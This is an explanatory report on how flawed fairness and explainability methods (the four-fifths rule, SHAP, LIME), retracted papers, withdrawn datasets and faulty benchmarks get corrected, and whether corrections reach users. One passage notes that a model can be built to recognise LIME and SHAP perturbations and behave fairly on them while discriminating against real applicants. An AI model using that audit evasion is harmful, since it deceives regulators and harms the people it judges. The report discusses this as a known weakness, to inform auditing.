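Suppose one employer hires 50% of the men who apply and 38% of the women. The ratio is 38/50 = 0.76, so the employer fails. Another hires 4% of the men and 3.3% of the women. The ratio is 0.825, so this employer passes.

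The ratio doesn't account for how many people applied. If the first employer had 50 applicants of each sex, it hired 25 men and 19 women. A fair procedure would produce a gap at least that large by chance more than one time in five. If the second employer had 100,000 applicants of each sex, it hired 4,000 men and 3,300 women, which chance can't plausibly explain. The second employer passes even though the evidence against it is stronger. The 1978 guidelines allow for such cases by accepting that a smaller difference can amount to adverse impact and a larger one may not, but a program that only compares the ratio with 0.8 omits that exception.

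The result also depends on which groups the employer compares. Suppose equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women apply, and a firm hires 60% of the Black men and white women but 40% of the Black women and white men. It has hired half the applicants of each sex and half of each race, so both ratios are 1, but it has hired Black women at only two-thirds the rate of Black men. Kaye and Dixon describe this problem, which is known as "fairness gerrymandering".

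Outside hiring, it may be unclear what counts as selection. Suppose a bank's software blocks 2% of one group's payments as suspected fraud and 6% of another's. The software blocks the second group's payments three times as often, but if the bank counts the payments that go through as selections, the ratio is 94/98 = 0.96, a comfortable pass.

Some software also uses the rule as a target and adjusts data to remove disparate impact. The first employer could reach that target without hiring any more women, because cutting the hiring rate for men from 50% to 47% would raise the ratio to 0.81. The ratio also doesn't show whether the people hired were the best qualified, another criticism that Kaye and Dixon cite.

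The rule can still serve its original purpose. In June 2023, the chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission called it "a check", one standard that investigators use at the start of an inquiry. They can then ask about sample sizes, subgroups and qualifications, but when the rule is implemented in code, the inquiry may end with the ratio.

### SHAP and the choice of players

SHAP adapts an idea that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Each player's share is the average amount by which the winnings rise when that player joins the team, taken over every possible order in which the players could join one at a time.

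In SHAP, the players are the model's input features, such as a loan applicant's income and age, and the winnings are the model's prediction. Let v(S) be the prediction when only the features in the set S are known. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = the average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over all possible orders,

where S contains the features that come before i. The shares add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

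The answer depends on which features the analyst includes. Suppose a credit model uses only income, and a high income puts one applicant's score 20 points above the average. If the analyst includes only income, it gets all 20 points. Suppose the analyst also includes monthly spending, which in this data rises and falls exactly with income. Either feature is enough to predict the score, so whichever is added first gets 20 points and the other gets none. Averaged over both orders, each gets 10, although the model never uses spending.

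A different version of SHAP gives spending no credit by combining features as if they were independent and running the model on invented people, such as high earners who spend almost nothing. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a forbidden feature should prefer this version, but must accept explanations that rest partly on the model's outputs for these invented people. The arithmetic is correct in both versions, so rechecking it won't show which one the auditor needed.

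Kaye and Dixon cite the same weakness, that analysts must decide which features count as players and which are redundant. They also cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools couldn't accurately describe what the values meant, and some trusted the tools because they were popular. Calculating the values exactly can also take too much computation. A model with 30 features has more than a billion possible sets of known features, so software usually has to approximate.

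SHAP divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the model's features. A rejected applicant usually wants to know what would have led to approval, and the feature with the largest share isn't necessarily the one the applicant should change.

### LIME's local approximations

LIME, which dates from 2016, explains one prediction at a time. It makes many slightly altered copies of an input, for example by removing words or changing pixels, and records the model's prediction for each. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, LIME then fits a simple model to these results, typically a linear regression, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The simple model's coefficients indicate which features mattered most for that prediction.

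Because LIME alters the input at random, a second run on the same case can give a different explanation. Each explanation also covers only the model's behaviour on inputs similar to that case. If a model rejects every applicant under 30 or over 60, small changes in age make no difference for a 45-year-old, so LIME gives age no weight. That is accurate for applicants around 45, but it misses that the model rejects other people for their age.

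Many of the altered copies look unlike real data, so a dishonest developer can build a model that recognises them and treats them fairly while discriminating against real applicants. Kaye and Dixon note that researchers have fooled both LIME and SHAP. Both methods are therefore much safer for developers debugging their own models than for regulators checking someone else's.

### Should a catalog warn or remove?

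There is a good case for keeping SHAP, LIME and the four-fifths rule in a catalog and adding a warning, because all three have legitimate uses and researchers disagree about how well SHAP and LIME work. A developer might use SHAP or LIME to find out that an X-ray model is recognising chest drains rather than collapsed lungs. The four-fifths rule can show an employer that a hiring procedure needs a closer look.

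Removing the entries would also do little to stop misuse. The OECD's page for the SHAP software, *SHAP*, shows more than 18,000 bookmarks on GitHub, and most of those users presumably didn't need the OECD to find it. Regulators will keep receiving results from such methods and must know how to read them. *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation* (Sheh, 2026), a presentation to US insurance regulators, covered how SHAP works, how to interpret its values and which alternatives exist. A catalog entry could cover the same points more briefly.

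A warning helps only if it describes the likely misuse. The OECD's disclaimer doesn't, because it is the same for every tool. For software based on the four-fifths rule, a better warning might read: "Designed for US hiring. A ratio above 0.8 does not prove fairness. Check sample sizes, combined groups and which outcome you are counting." That is 23 words, and the OECD's form allows 80 for a tool's description.

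At least one entry already contains a warning of this sort. The OECD's entry for the *AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit* warns that the toolkit isn't "one size fits all" and may omit risks that apply to the reader. The toolkit comes from the UK's data protection regulator, which gains nothing by overselling it. A company that submits its own product has less reason to disclose the product's limits, so a catalog that relies on submitters for warnings will tend to get them for the entries that need them least.

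Removing a method from a catalog makes sense when the method has no valid use left, or when a better one does the same job. Until then, a specific warning lets people keep using the method where it works and prompts them to check whether it suits their purpose.

### The entries after the audit

At first the World Privacy Forum was optimistic. Dixon told VentureBeat that the OECD had "already indicated a willingness to work with us to make this better". She thought AI governance tools in general could improve meaningfully within six months with concentrated effort.

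At least nine of the 15 entries that the study criticised were still in the catalog more than a year later, at some point between April 2025 and June 2026. They included AI Fairness 360, which the OECD still listed in April 2025, and ShapleyVIC and Beta Shapley, which it listed that November. Two others were *Aequitas*, another fairness toolkit, and *Microsoft InterpretML*, software that includes SHAP and LIME. The descriptions of the main criticised methods had no warnings apart from the general disclaimer.

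| Entry | The criticism | How the OECD's entry describes it |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP (metric) | Users misread the values, which depend on the analyst's choices | A "theoretically sound approach" |
| LIME (metric) | Explanations vary between runs, and developers can manipulate them | A "powerful tool", especially in healthcare, finance and legal decisions |
| Aequitas | It uses the 80% threshold | Easy to use, with no mention of the threshold |
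| InterpretML | It includes SHAP and LIME | A help with meeting regulatory requirements |

The OECD rewrote its SHAP entry but made it worse. In the older description, the OECD neutrally explained that SHAP assigns each feature an importance value. In the newer one, it praises the method for dividing credit "fairly" and lists "feature independence" among its desirable properties, which presents one of SHAP's best-known weaknesses as a strength. Shapley's theory doesn't guarantee feature independence. Some ways of calculating SHAP assume it, and the assumption fails whenever features are correlated, as income and spending are.

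Readers could spot other errors in the OECD's catalog by comparing entries, even without knowing how the methods work. The metric pages for SHAP and LIME show the same numbers of citations (18,717), GitHub bookmarks (11,500) and copies (1,800), so at least one page is wrong. Another page, *mlr*, has the name of a general machine-learning package but LIME's description.

It is also unclear how strictly the OECD applies its two-year rule. Kaye and Dixon's notes date the Aequitas entry to February 2022, and it was still listed in December 2025. Someone may have updated it in the meantime, but the page shows no revision date.

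The OECD states in its disclosures that it can't guarantee the accuracy of what others submit. That is reasonable for a catalog that takes submissions from around the world and imports others automatically, because testing every tool would take a large technical staff. But responding to a published criticism takes far less work than vetting every entry in advance. Kaye and Dixon had listed the 15 entries and explained what was wrong with the methods, so the OECD only had to judge the criticism and edit a few paragraphs.

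The catalog also lists a report that, according to the OECD's summary, found tools for auditing recruitment AI "often inadequate" for ensuring compliance with UK equality law. The Aequitas page doesn't mention that report, so readers who find the tool may not see the criticism.

### Catalogs that remove or re-rate entries

Catalogs in older fields have done more about flawed entries. From 1997, a US health agency ran a registry of programmes for preventing and treating mental illness and addiction, later called the National Registry of Evidence-based Programs and Practices. Programme developers could submit their own work. In 2015 the registry introduced stricter criteria and began re-reviewing older entries. Its reviewers could rate a programme as ineffective for a particular outcome. The OECD catalog has no equivalent rating.

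The agency suspended the registry in January 2018. Its head, Elinore McCance-Katz, argued that relying on developers' submissions had skewed the selection of programmes, leaving too few for people with serious mental illness. The OECD catalog also depends on submissions, so it could have the same bias towards tools whose makers want publicity. But the suspension also stopped reviews of well-supported programmes, much as fully deprecating a benchmark discards its sound items.

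The What Works Clearinghouse, which the US Department of Education set up in 2002, rated studies of teaching programmes against published standards and had a process for correcting individual entries. If someone presented evidence that a rating was wrong, the clearinghouse could order a quality review. A researcher who had not worked on the original rating reassessed the study and examined how the first reviewers had reached their decision. If those reviewers had made a mistake, the clearinghouse published a revision.

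An AI catalog could copy this procedure without testing every tool, because a review begins only when someone brings evidence. The catalog would also need published criteria. A second reviewer can check whether a study met a written standard for randomised trials, but the OECD has no comparable standard for whether an explanation method is good enough to list, so a reviewer of the SHAP entry would have little to check it against. Kaye and Dixon propose adding fields for a tool's context of use, its validity and reliability, and any conflicts of interest, which would give a reviewer specific claims to examine.

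The OECD has deleted a method from another of its collections, its guidelines for testing chemicals. Laboratories used guideline 401 to measure how poisonous a substance is when swallowed. They gave animals different doses and estimated the LD50, the dose that kills half of them. By 2001 the OECD had three alternative guidelines that needed fewer animals, and it deleted guideline 401 in December 2002.

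OECD members must accept one another's chemical safety data if the laboratory followed an OECD guideline and good laboratory practice. After the deletion, companies that began new tests under guideline 401 could no longer rely on this rule, though it still covered results from earlier tests. Companies therefore had a strong reason to switch, and alternatives were available.

Removing a tool from the OECD's AI catalog would currently have no official meaning, because the OECD insists that a listing is not an endorsement. The developer would lose little except publicity. The OECD also doesn't own SHAP or LIME, whereas it owned guideline 401 and could decide when the text stopped applying.

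SHAP and LIME can be replaced for some uses. Kaye and Dixon cite research recommending that high-stakes decisions rely, where possible, on models simple enough for people to interpret directly, instead of complex models with explanations added afterwards. A lender could use a short points table, for example, and show rejected applicants exactly where they lost points. The OECD could recommend this option in its SHAP and LIME entries without deleting either entry, and developers who only want to debug a complex model could keep using both methods.

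## Do corrections reach the people who relied on the error?

If the OECD added a warning to its catalog's SHAP entry tomorrow, a regulator who took the method from the catalog last year wouldn't see it without returning to the page. Scientific journals have faced this problem for much longer than AI evaluators, and researchers have measured how well journals handle it by following thousands of retracted papers to find out who kept using them.

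### How a journal retracts a paper

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) issued the third version of its *Retraction guidelines* for journals in September 2025. Under these guidelines, retractions are meant to correct the literature, not to punish authors, so a journal can retract a paper for an honest mistake as well as for fraud. The journal's editor decides whether to retract, unless the editor has a conflict of interest. The publisher may help investigate and may co-sign the notice, but COPE wants to keep business interests out of the decision.

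A retraction notice should be free to read and should explain what is wrong with the paper, but many don't explain it. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch, a news site that covers retractions, that some notices state little more than the fact of the retraction. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found little or no explanation for about 56% of its sample. Someone who used one table from such a paper can't tell whether that table was wrong.

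COPE tells editors to publish the notice as soon as they are convinced that a paper is seriously flawed, without waiting for uncooperative authors or for a university to finish its own inquiry. But it sets no deadline. Andrew Grey, a researcher at the University of Auckland who has exposed many unreliable papers, thinks a notice should appear within a few weeks of the decision, and says it can take many months. An editor can control that delay. Chescheir's defence is that the time needed to reach a decision varies widely, which is true but doesn't explain a delay after the decision.

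In the meantime, the editor can publish an expression of concern, the warning described earlier. The editor may then find that no change is needed, or the journal may correct or retract the paper. If the doubts cannot be resolved, the warning stays permanently.

Retraction notices are scattered across thousands of journals, so Retraction Watch started a database of them. Crossref, which registers identifiers for publications, now distributes it. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) counted 62,735 retracted papers in the database's 30 October 2026 copy. Journals issued the first notice for 13,210 of them in 2023, many because of paper mills, businesses that produce fake research for sale. PubMed, the main index of medical papers, flagged only 88.8% of the retracted papers that had a PubMed number, so a doctor who checked only PubMed would miss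 about one in nine of these retractions.

### Citations that ignore the retraction

The largest study of how authors cite retracted papers covers biomedicine. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) searched about two million open-access articles for sentences citing 7,813 retracted papers from PubMed. They found 13,252 such sentences in articles published after the year of the retraction, and only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Authors cited the papers in much the same way before and after they were retracted.

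Some authors could not have known about the retraction. If a journal retracts a paper in December, an article that cites it in January counts as citing it after the retraction, although its authors probably finished writing months earlier. Counting sentences can also understate how many authors knew of a retraction, because an article that cites a paper three times may mention the retraction only once. Neither effect is likely to explain a figure as low as 5.4%, and most of the earlier broad-sample studies that Hsiao and Schneider list found between 3% and 8%.

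Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, allowed more time for news of a retraction to spread. Gracia randomly selected 400 papers retracted at least two years earlier and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, an open index of research. Of those 397, 212 (53%) had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. The typical paper had one such citation, while a single paper accounted for 637 of the 2,210. OpenAlex correctly marked 392 of the 397 as retracted, so the information was available, but the citing authors apparently hadn't checked.

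Retraction reduces citations, though studies without a comparison group can miss this. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* found that about 30% of the retracted papers with any citations received more after retraction than before, and suggested that retraction was not associated with a fall in citations. But a paper retracted a year after publication would normally have received most of its citations after that point anyway. Mohasel Arjomandi compared 11,788 retracted papers with others from the same journal and year. The retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the others in the five years before retraction, but only 0.47 times as many in the second year after it, a relative fall of nearly two-thirds. They still gained about two citations each that year.

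*Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* reports that 51.1% of retracted AI papers had more citations than the average for their field, and treats this as a sign of continuing influence. But the citation counts include citations from before the retraction, so they don't show whether people still use the papers or whether the papers were only popular in the past.

Publicity makes a large difference. In 1998 *The Lancet* published Andrew Wakefield's paper linking a vaccine to autism. It partly retracted the paper in 2004 and fully retracted it in 2010, amid heavy press coverage. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* found that 38.2% of the works that cited the paper between 2005 and 2010 mentioned the partial retraction, and 71.7% of those that cited it between 2011 and 2018 mentioned one of the two retractions. Few retracted papers, and probably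 no faulty benchmark, will get that much attention.

### From a retracted trial to a treatment guideline

Citing a retracted paper without mentioning the retraction may do no harm if the citation only supports a passing remark. Harm is more likely when someone uses the retracted data in a new calculation. Medicine has many such cases because doctors rely on systematic reviews, which collect all the trials of a treatment, and on meta-analyses, which combine the trials' results into one estimate.

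In the VITALITY study, published in the *BMJ* as *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) identified 1,330 retracted randomised trials and searched their citations for reviews that had used the data. They found 847 reviews containing 4,095 affected meta-analyses. They could reproduce the published results of 3,902 of these meta-analyses, and recalculated each one without the retracted trials.

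| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Whether the effect was statistically significant | 16.0% |
| Both | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

Most of the results therefore kept both their direction and their significance. The reason lies in how a meta-analysis works. It takes a weighted average, so if the retracted trials have a share s of the weight and an average effect d, and the sound trials have an average effect m, the published result is

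(1 − s)m + sd.

The formula for a test with broken items has the same form. In the typical affected meta-analysis, about one trial in six was retracted. If all trials have equal weight and the sound ones show an effect of +1, a single retracted trial reverses the result only if its own effect is below −5. If one trial in three is retracted, its effect only has to be below −2. Xu and colleagues found that the odds of the effect changing direction were 2.6 times as high for meta-analyses with ten trials as for those with 20 or more.

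Xu and colleagues write that a retracted trial contaminates about three reviews on average, but that average covers only the 312 trials that were included in any review. The search found no reviews that included the other 1,018 trials, more than three-quarters of the total.

The researchers then looked for guidelines that drew on the worst-affected reviews and found 157 guideline documents that used evidence from 68 reviews. Not all of these necessarily gave bad advice. For example, a 2014 American guideline on nausea after surgery cited a review comparing two drugs. Removing the retracted trials left only three of the 19 in that comparison, and the apparent difference between the drugs disappeared. The guideline hadn't used that comparison, but it had relied on such meta-analyses to call the safety of anti-nausea drugs "well established", and all eight of the review's trials on one drug's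 effect on dizziness were retracted.

Of the 847 reviews, 324 appeared after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials they used. A check against the Retraction Watch database before publication could have caught those retractions. The other 523 appeared before any of their trials were retracted, so somebody would have had to tell the reviewers later. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a finding that only 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction.

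### Beta-blockers before surgery

A European guideline on heart drugs shows how long the last step can take even when everyone in the field has heard about the problem. Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure, and doctors hoped that giving them before an operation would prevent heart attacks. The main evidence came from the DECREASE trials, led by Don Poldermans at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. In the first, a trial of only 112 high-risk patients published in 1999, 3.4% of those who received a beta-blocker died of heart trouble or had a heart attack, compared with 34% of the others.

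In 2008 a much larger trial called POISE, with 8,351 patients, had a different result. Patients on a beta-blocker had fewer heart attacks but more strokes, and more of them died (3.1% against 2.3%). The European Society of Cardiology nevertheless recommended beta-blockers for high-risk surgery in its 2009 guideline, which was written by a group that Poldermans chaired.

Erasmus dismissed Poldermans in November 2011, after an inquiry found breaches of scientific integrity. Poldermans denied any deliberate wrongdoing. The European guideline remained in force. In July 2013, Sonia Bouri and colleagues at Imperial College London pooled the nine trials whose data they considered secure, leaving out the DECREASE trials. In those nine trials, starting a beta-blocker before surgery raised the risk of death within 30 days by 27%. Days later, the European society and its American counterparts announced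 that doctors should decide case by case whether to start the drugs, not start them routinely. The revised guideline followed in August 2014, two years and eight months after the dismissal.

The society could have warned doctors much earlier, because the evidence behind its advice was clearly in doubt by the end of 2011. That doubt was enough to justify a warning, even if the society did not know whether beta-blockers caused deaths. NIST applied a similar standard to its suspect random number generator.

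How much harm the delay caused is disputed. In January 2014, Graham Cole and Darrel Francis, who had worked on the 2013 analysis, estimated in the *European Heart Journal* that the advice might have led to as many as 800,000 deaths in Europe over five years. The journal quickly took the article down. An estimate of this kind multiplies three quantities:

extra deaths = N × q × (R − 1),

where N is the number of people who received the drug because of the guideline, q is their risk of death without it, and R is the relative risk with it. Suppose a million people received the drug and 2% would have died anyway. With R at 1.27, the drug causes 5,400 extra deaths. But the statistical interval for R ran from 1.01 to 1.60, which gives anywhere from 200 to 12,000.

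N is even less certain, because nobody recorded how many doctors followed the guideline or would have prescribed the drug without it. Without those records, nobody can calculate the harm with much confidence. R may not apply to the guideline's advice. POISE supplied about four-fifths of the patients in the 2013 analysis and gave a high dose from a few hours before surgery, whereas the European guideline advised starting with a low dose at least a week ahead. These objections weaken the figure of 800,000 but don't show that the advice was safe.

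### Withdrawn datasets and benchmarks

AI researchers have also kept using datasets after their makers withdrew them. In 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of photographs of well-known people, and Duke University took down DukeMTMC, a collection of video of people walking on its campus. Critics had objected that the people in them had not consented. In 2021 Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan reported on nearly 1,000 papers that cited these datasets or another collection of faces. Researchers had kept using both withdrawn datasets, partly because other websites still offered copies and people had built new datasets from them.

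A takedown also removes the most obvious place for a notice. When a journal retracts a paper, it normally leaves the text online, marked as retracted, so a reader who follows an old link learns what happened. Someone who follows a link to a deleted dataset finds nothing and may look for a copy. It would be better to delete the images but keep the page, with the reason for the withdrawal and a list of known derivatives.

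A warning about a benchmark may appear in a different place from the benchmark itself. OpenAI published its criticism of SWE-bench Pro on its own website. A programmer who gets the benchmark from Scale AI, or sees a score in another company's product launch, may never see that criticism.

A developer might reasonably include a SWE-bench Verified score so that readers can compare a new model with one from 2025. Counting all the model reports that still contain such scores would therefore overstate the problem, just as counting all citations of a retracted paper would include some made for good reasons. Counting how many of the model reports mention the benchmark's flaws would be more informative.

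### Models as readers

People increasingly ask AI models about laws, standards and research, and the models may have learned from uncorrected copies. Gracia looked for official corrections in several public datasets that developers use to train models. In one collection of EU law, 1,989 of the 2,082 passages Gracia could test (95.5%) still contained the error. For example, the French text of one directive required employers to keep certain records for at least one year, although the EU had corrected this to two years.

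The scientific texts were similar. Gracia estimated that peS2o, a large collection of research papers, included about 12,200 that journals had retracted before December 2022. For 115 of a sample of 145 (79%), nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. A few confirmed errors from internet standards also remained on other websites, usually without the corrected text.

Gracia then asked five models 59 questions whose answers depended on a correction to EU law. In 168 of the 295 replies, the models gave neither the erroneous version nor the corrected one. Of the other 127 replies, 57 (45%) gave the erroneous version, about as many as random guessing between the two would produce.

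In one part of the study, the models saw both the erroneous and the corrected passage and had to choose the one that applied. They picked the corrected passage 53% of the time. Their choice depended mostly on the order, since the four larger models chose the second passage in 82–95% of cases. When each passage had a date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, the models picked the corrected one 93% of the time overall. The four larger models were right at least 99% of the time, and the smallest was right 65% of the time.

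A label in a prompt is an easy test because it practically gives the model the answer. The experiment doesn't show whether labels in training data would work as well. It also doesn't prove that the models' mistakes came from the datasets Gracia examined, since a model trained on legal texts was no more prone to the errors than the general model it was based on. Other reasons for caution are that Gracia co-founded a company that develops tools for this kind of problem, one AI model did nearly all the reading and judging, and several quality checks failed, though the paper reports each failure. Still, the difference between 53% and 93% is too large for these weaknesses to explain easily.

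Language models also have an advantage over human readers, because a developer can add a retraction label to one dataset or to the documents that a search tool retrieves. A developer can't make a million researchers check for retractions.

### Withdrawing dependent results

Notices can work much faster if the publisher knows which results depend on the faulty one. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model on 372 open mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three the next day because of a single sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on the construction it affected.

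OpenAI recorded the withdrawals in a public log and attached an explanation of the gap to each manuscript. It also revised 14 others, according to the Chinese news item *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (金融界, 2026). The revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements, replaced an outdated citation and clarified which assumptions and earlier results some manuscripts used. A spokesperson said OpenAI tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers that can't be repaired.

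A useful record for tracing dependent results shows which theorem or construction each manuscript uses. A list of citations is not enough, because a manuscript may cite another only as background and be unaffected by its errors. When a theorem or construction fails, someone can use the record to find every result that used it, check whether the faulty part was essential, and repair or withdraw the result. Without the record, the two dependent manuscripts could have stayed online until a reader noticed the same gap.

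OpenAI had an easier task than a medical journal because it controlled all 722 manuscripts and outsiders had had only a day to build on them. Dependence on an error is also unusually clear in mathematics, since a proof that needs a false step fails until someone finds a way around it. Removing a retracted trial from a meta-analysis, by contrast, may change the estimate only slightly.

Large releases can also make errors harder to find. An independent association of professional mathematicians complained that publishing more than 700 documents at once was a display of power rather than scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Terence Tao shared its statement. The objection to the size of the release has some force, because even a good record of dependencies can help spread news of an error only after someone has found it.

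AI evaluators could keep similar records. For each published score, a developer could record the benchmark's version, the grader and any decision that relied on the result. If METR then corrected a model's time horizon, the developer could search for every safeguard that depended on the old figure, instead of relying on employees' memory.

### Ways of telling people

| Means of notice | What it requires | Whom it misses |
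|---|---|---|
| Mark on the original page | A reader who opens that page again | People with a saved copy |
| Version number beside each score or citation | Authors who include it and readers who check for a newer one | Readers who assume that the number is current |
| Persistent identifier | Software that looks up the document's status | People using a copy without the identifier |
| Direct message | A list of users and their current addresses | Anonymous users and people further down the chain |
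| Check in a reference manager | An up-to-date database of retractions | People who don't use such software |

Marks on the original are now common, though not universal. In the computer science sample, about 82% of the official versions had a clear label, but copies in university archives might not have one. *Integrity in Radiation Oncology Research* found a watermark on 93.5% of 108 retracted papers. During the pandemic, journals and preprint servers left many retracted COVID-19 papers unmarked, so *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research* advises authors to find every place they have posted a copy. Marking the original can't be enough, because so many authors cite retracted papers without mentioning the retraction, even in fields where most retracted papers are marked. Many of these authors probably saved the paper before it was retracted or copied the reference from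 another article.

Version numbers and persistent identifiers don't alert anyone by themselves. A persistent identifier, such as a DOI, is a permanent code for a document that lets software match a paper with its retraction notice even if the title has changed. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend giving each version of a benchmark its own DOI and including the version next to the benchmark's name in every citation. Matching is still imperfect. Mohasel Arjomandi could connect only 83.3% of the retracted papers to an open citation index by DOI or PubMed number. Gracia had to find papers in peS2o by title and year, and got about 3% of the matches wrong.

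Reference managers, the programs that researchers use to store papers and format citations, can check for retractions automatically. Zotero and EndNote compare a user's library with the Retraction Watch database and display an alert. Er-Reguyeg, in *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology*, found that either program would have flagged every retracted paper in the sample, including those not marked as retracted on the website where readers found them. This doesn't show how many researchers would see the alert and act on it. Only a few journals ask authors to confirm that their references contain no retracted papers, although the software would make this easy.

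Direct messages go to people who have already cited a faulty paper and have no reason to look it up again. RetractoBot alerts authors that a paper they cited has since been retracted. The Feet of Clay Detector instead searches for articles that cite retracted work, and its creator, Guillaume Cabanac, has posted public comments on more than 1,700 of them. In a study cited by *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (2025), some authors resisted having citations of retracted work flagged.

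Authors have some reason to object if readers treat the flag as an accusation. Mohasel Arjomandi tested how well it predicts retraction in 10.5 million biomedical papers, using only the retractions known by the end of January 2024. Over the next 33 months, journals retracted 0.27% of the papers that cited one retracted paper, compared with 0.035% of those that cited none. The gap arose partly because retractions cluster in particular journals, but the odds of retraction were still about three times as high when papers were compared with others from the same journal and year. Journals later retracted only nine of the 1,000 papers with the most retracted references.

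That test counted retractions but not corrections, so it can't show how many flagged papers their authors corrected. This omission matters most for review articles, which made up 70% of the papers with five or more retracted references. Journals almost never retract a review for citing bad studies, and usually shouldn't. The review's authors need to remove those studies and check whether the conclusion still holds, as Xu and colleagues did for 3,902 meta-analyses.

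Most of this research measures whether a notice exists or could have reached someone, not whether it changed what that person did. Gracia's experiment compared choices made with and without a label, but its subjects were language models. A fair test on human readers would send alerts to a random half of the people who had cited a retracted paper, then compare how often each half corrected their work or cited the paper again. Benchmark publishers could run the same test with their registered users the next time they fix a grader.
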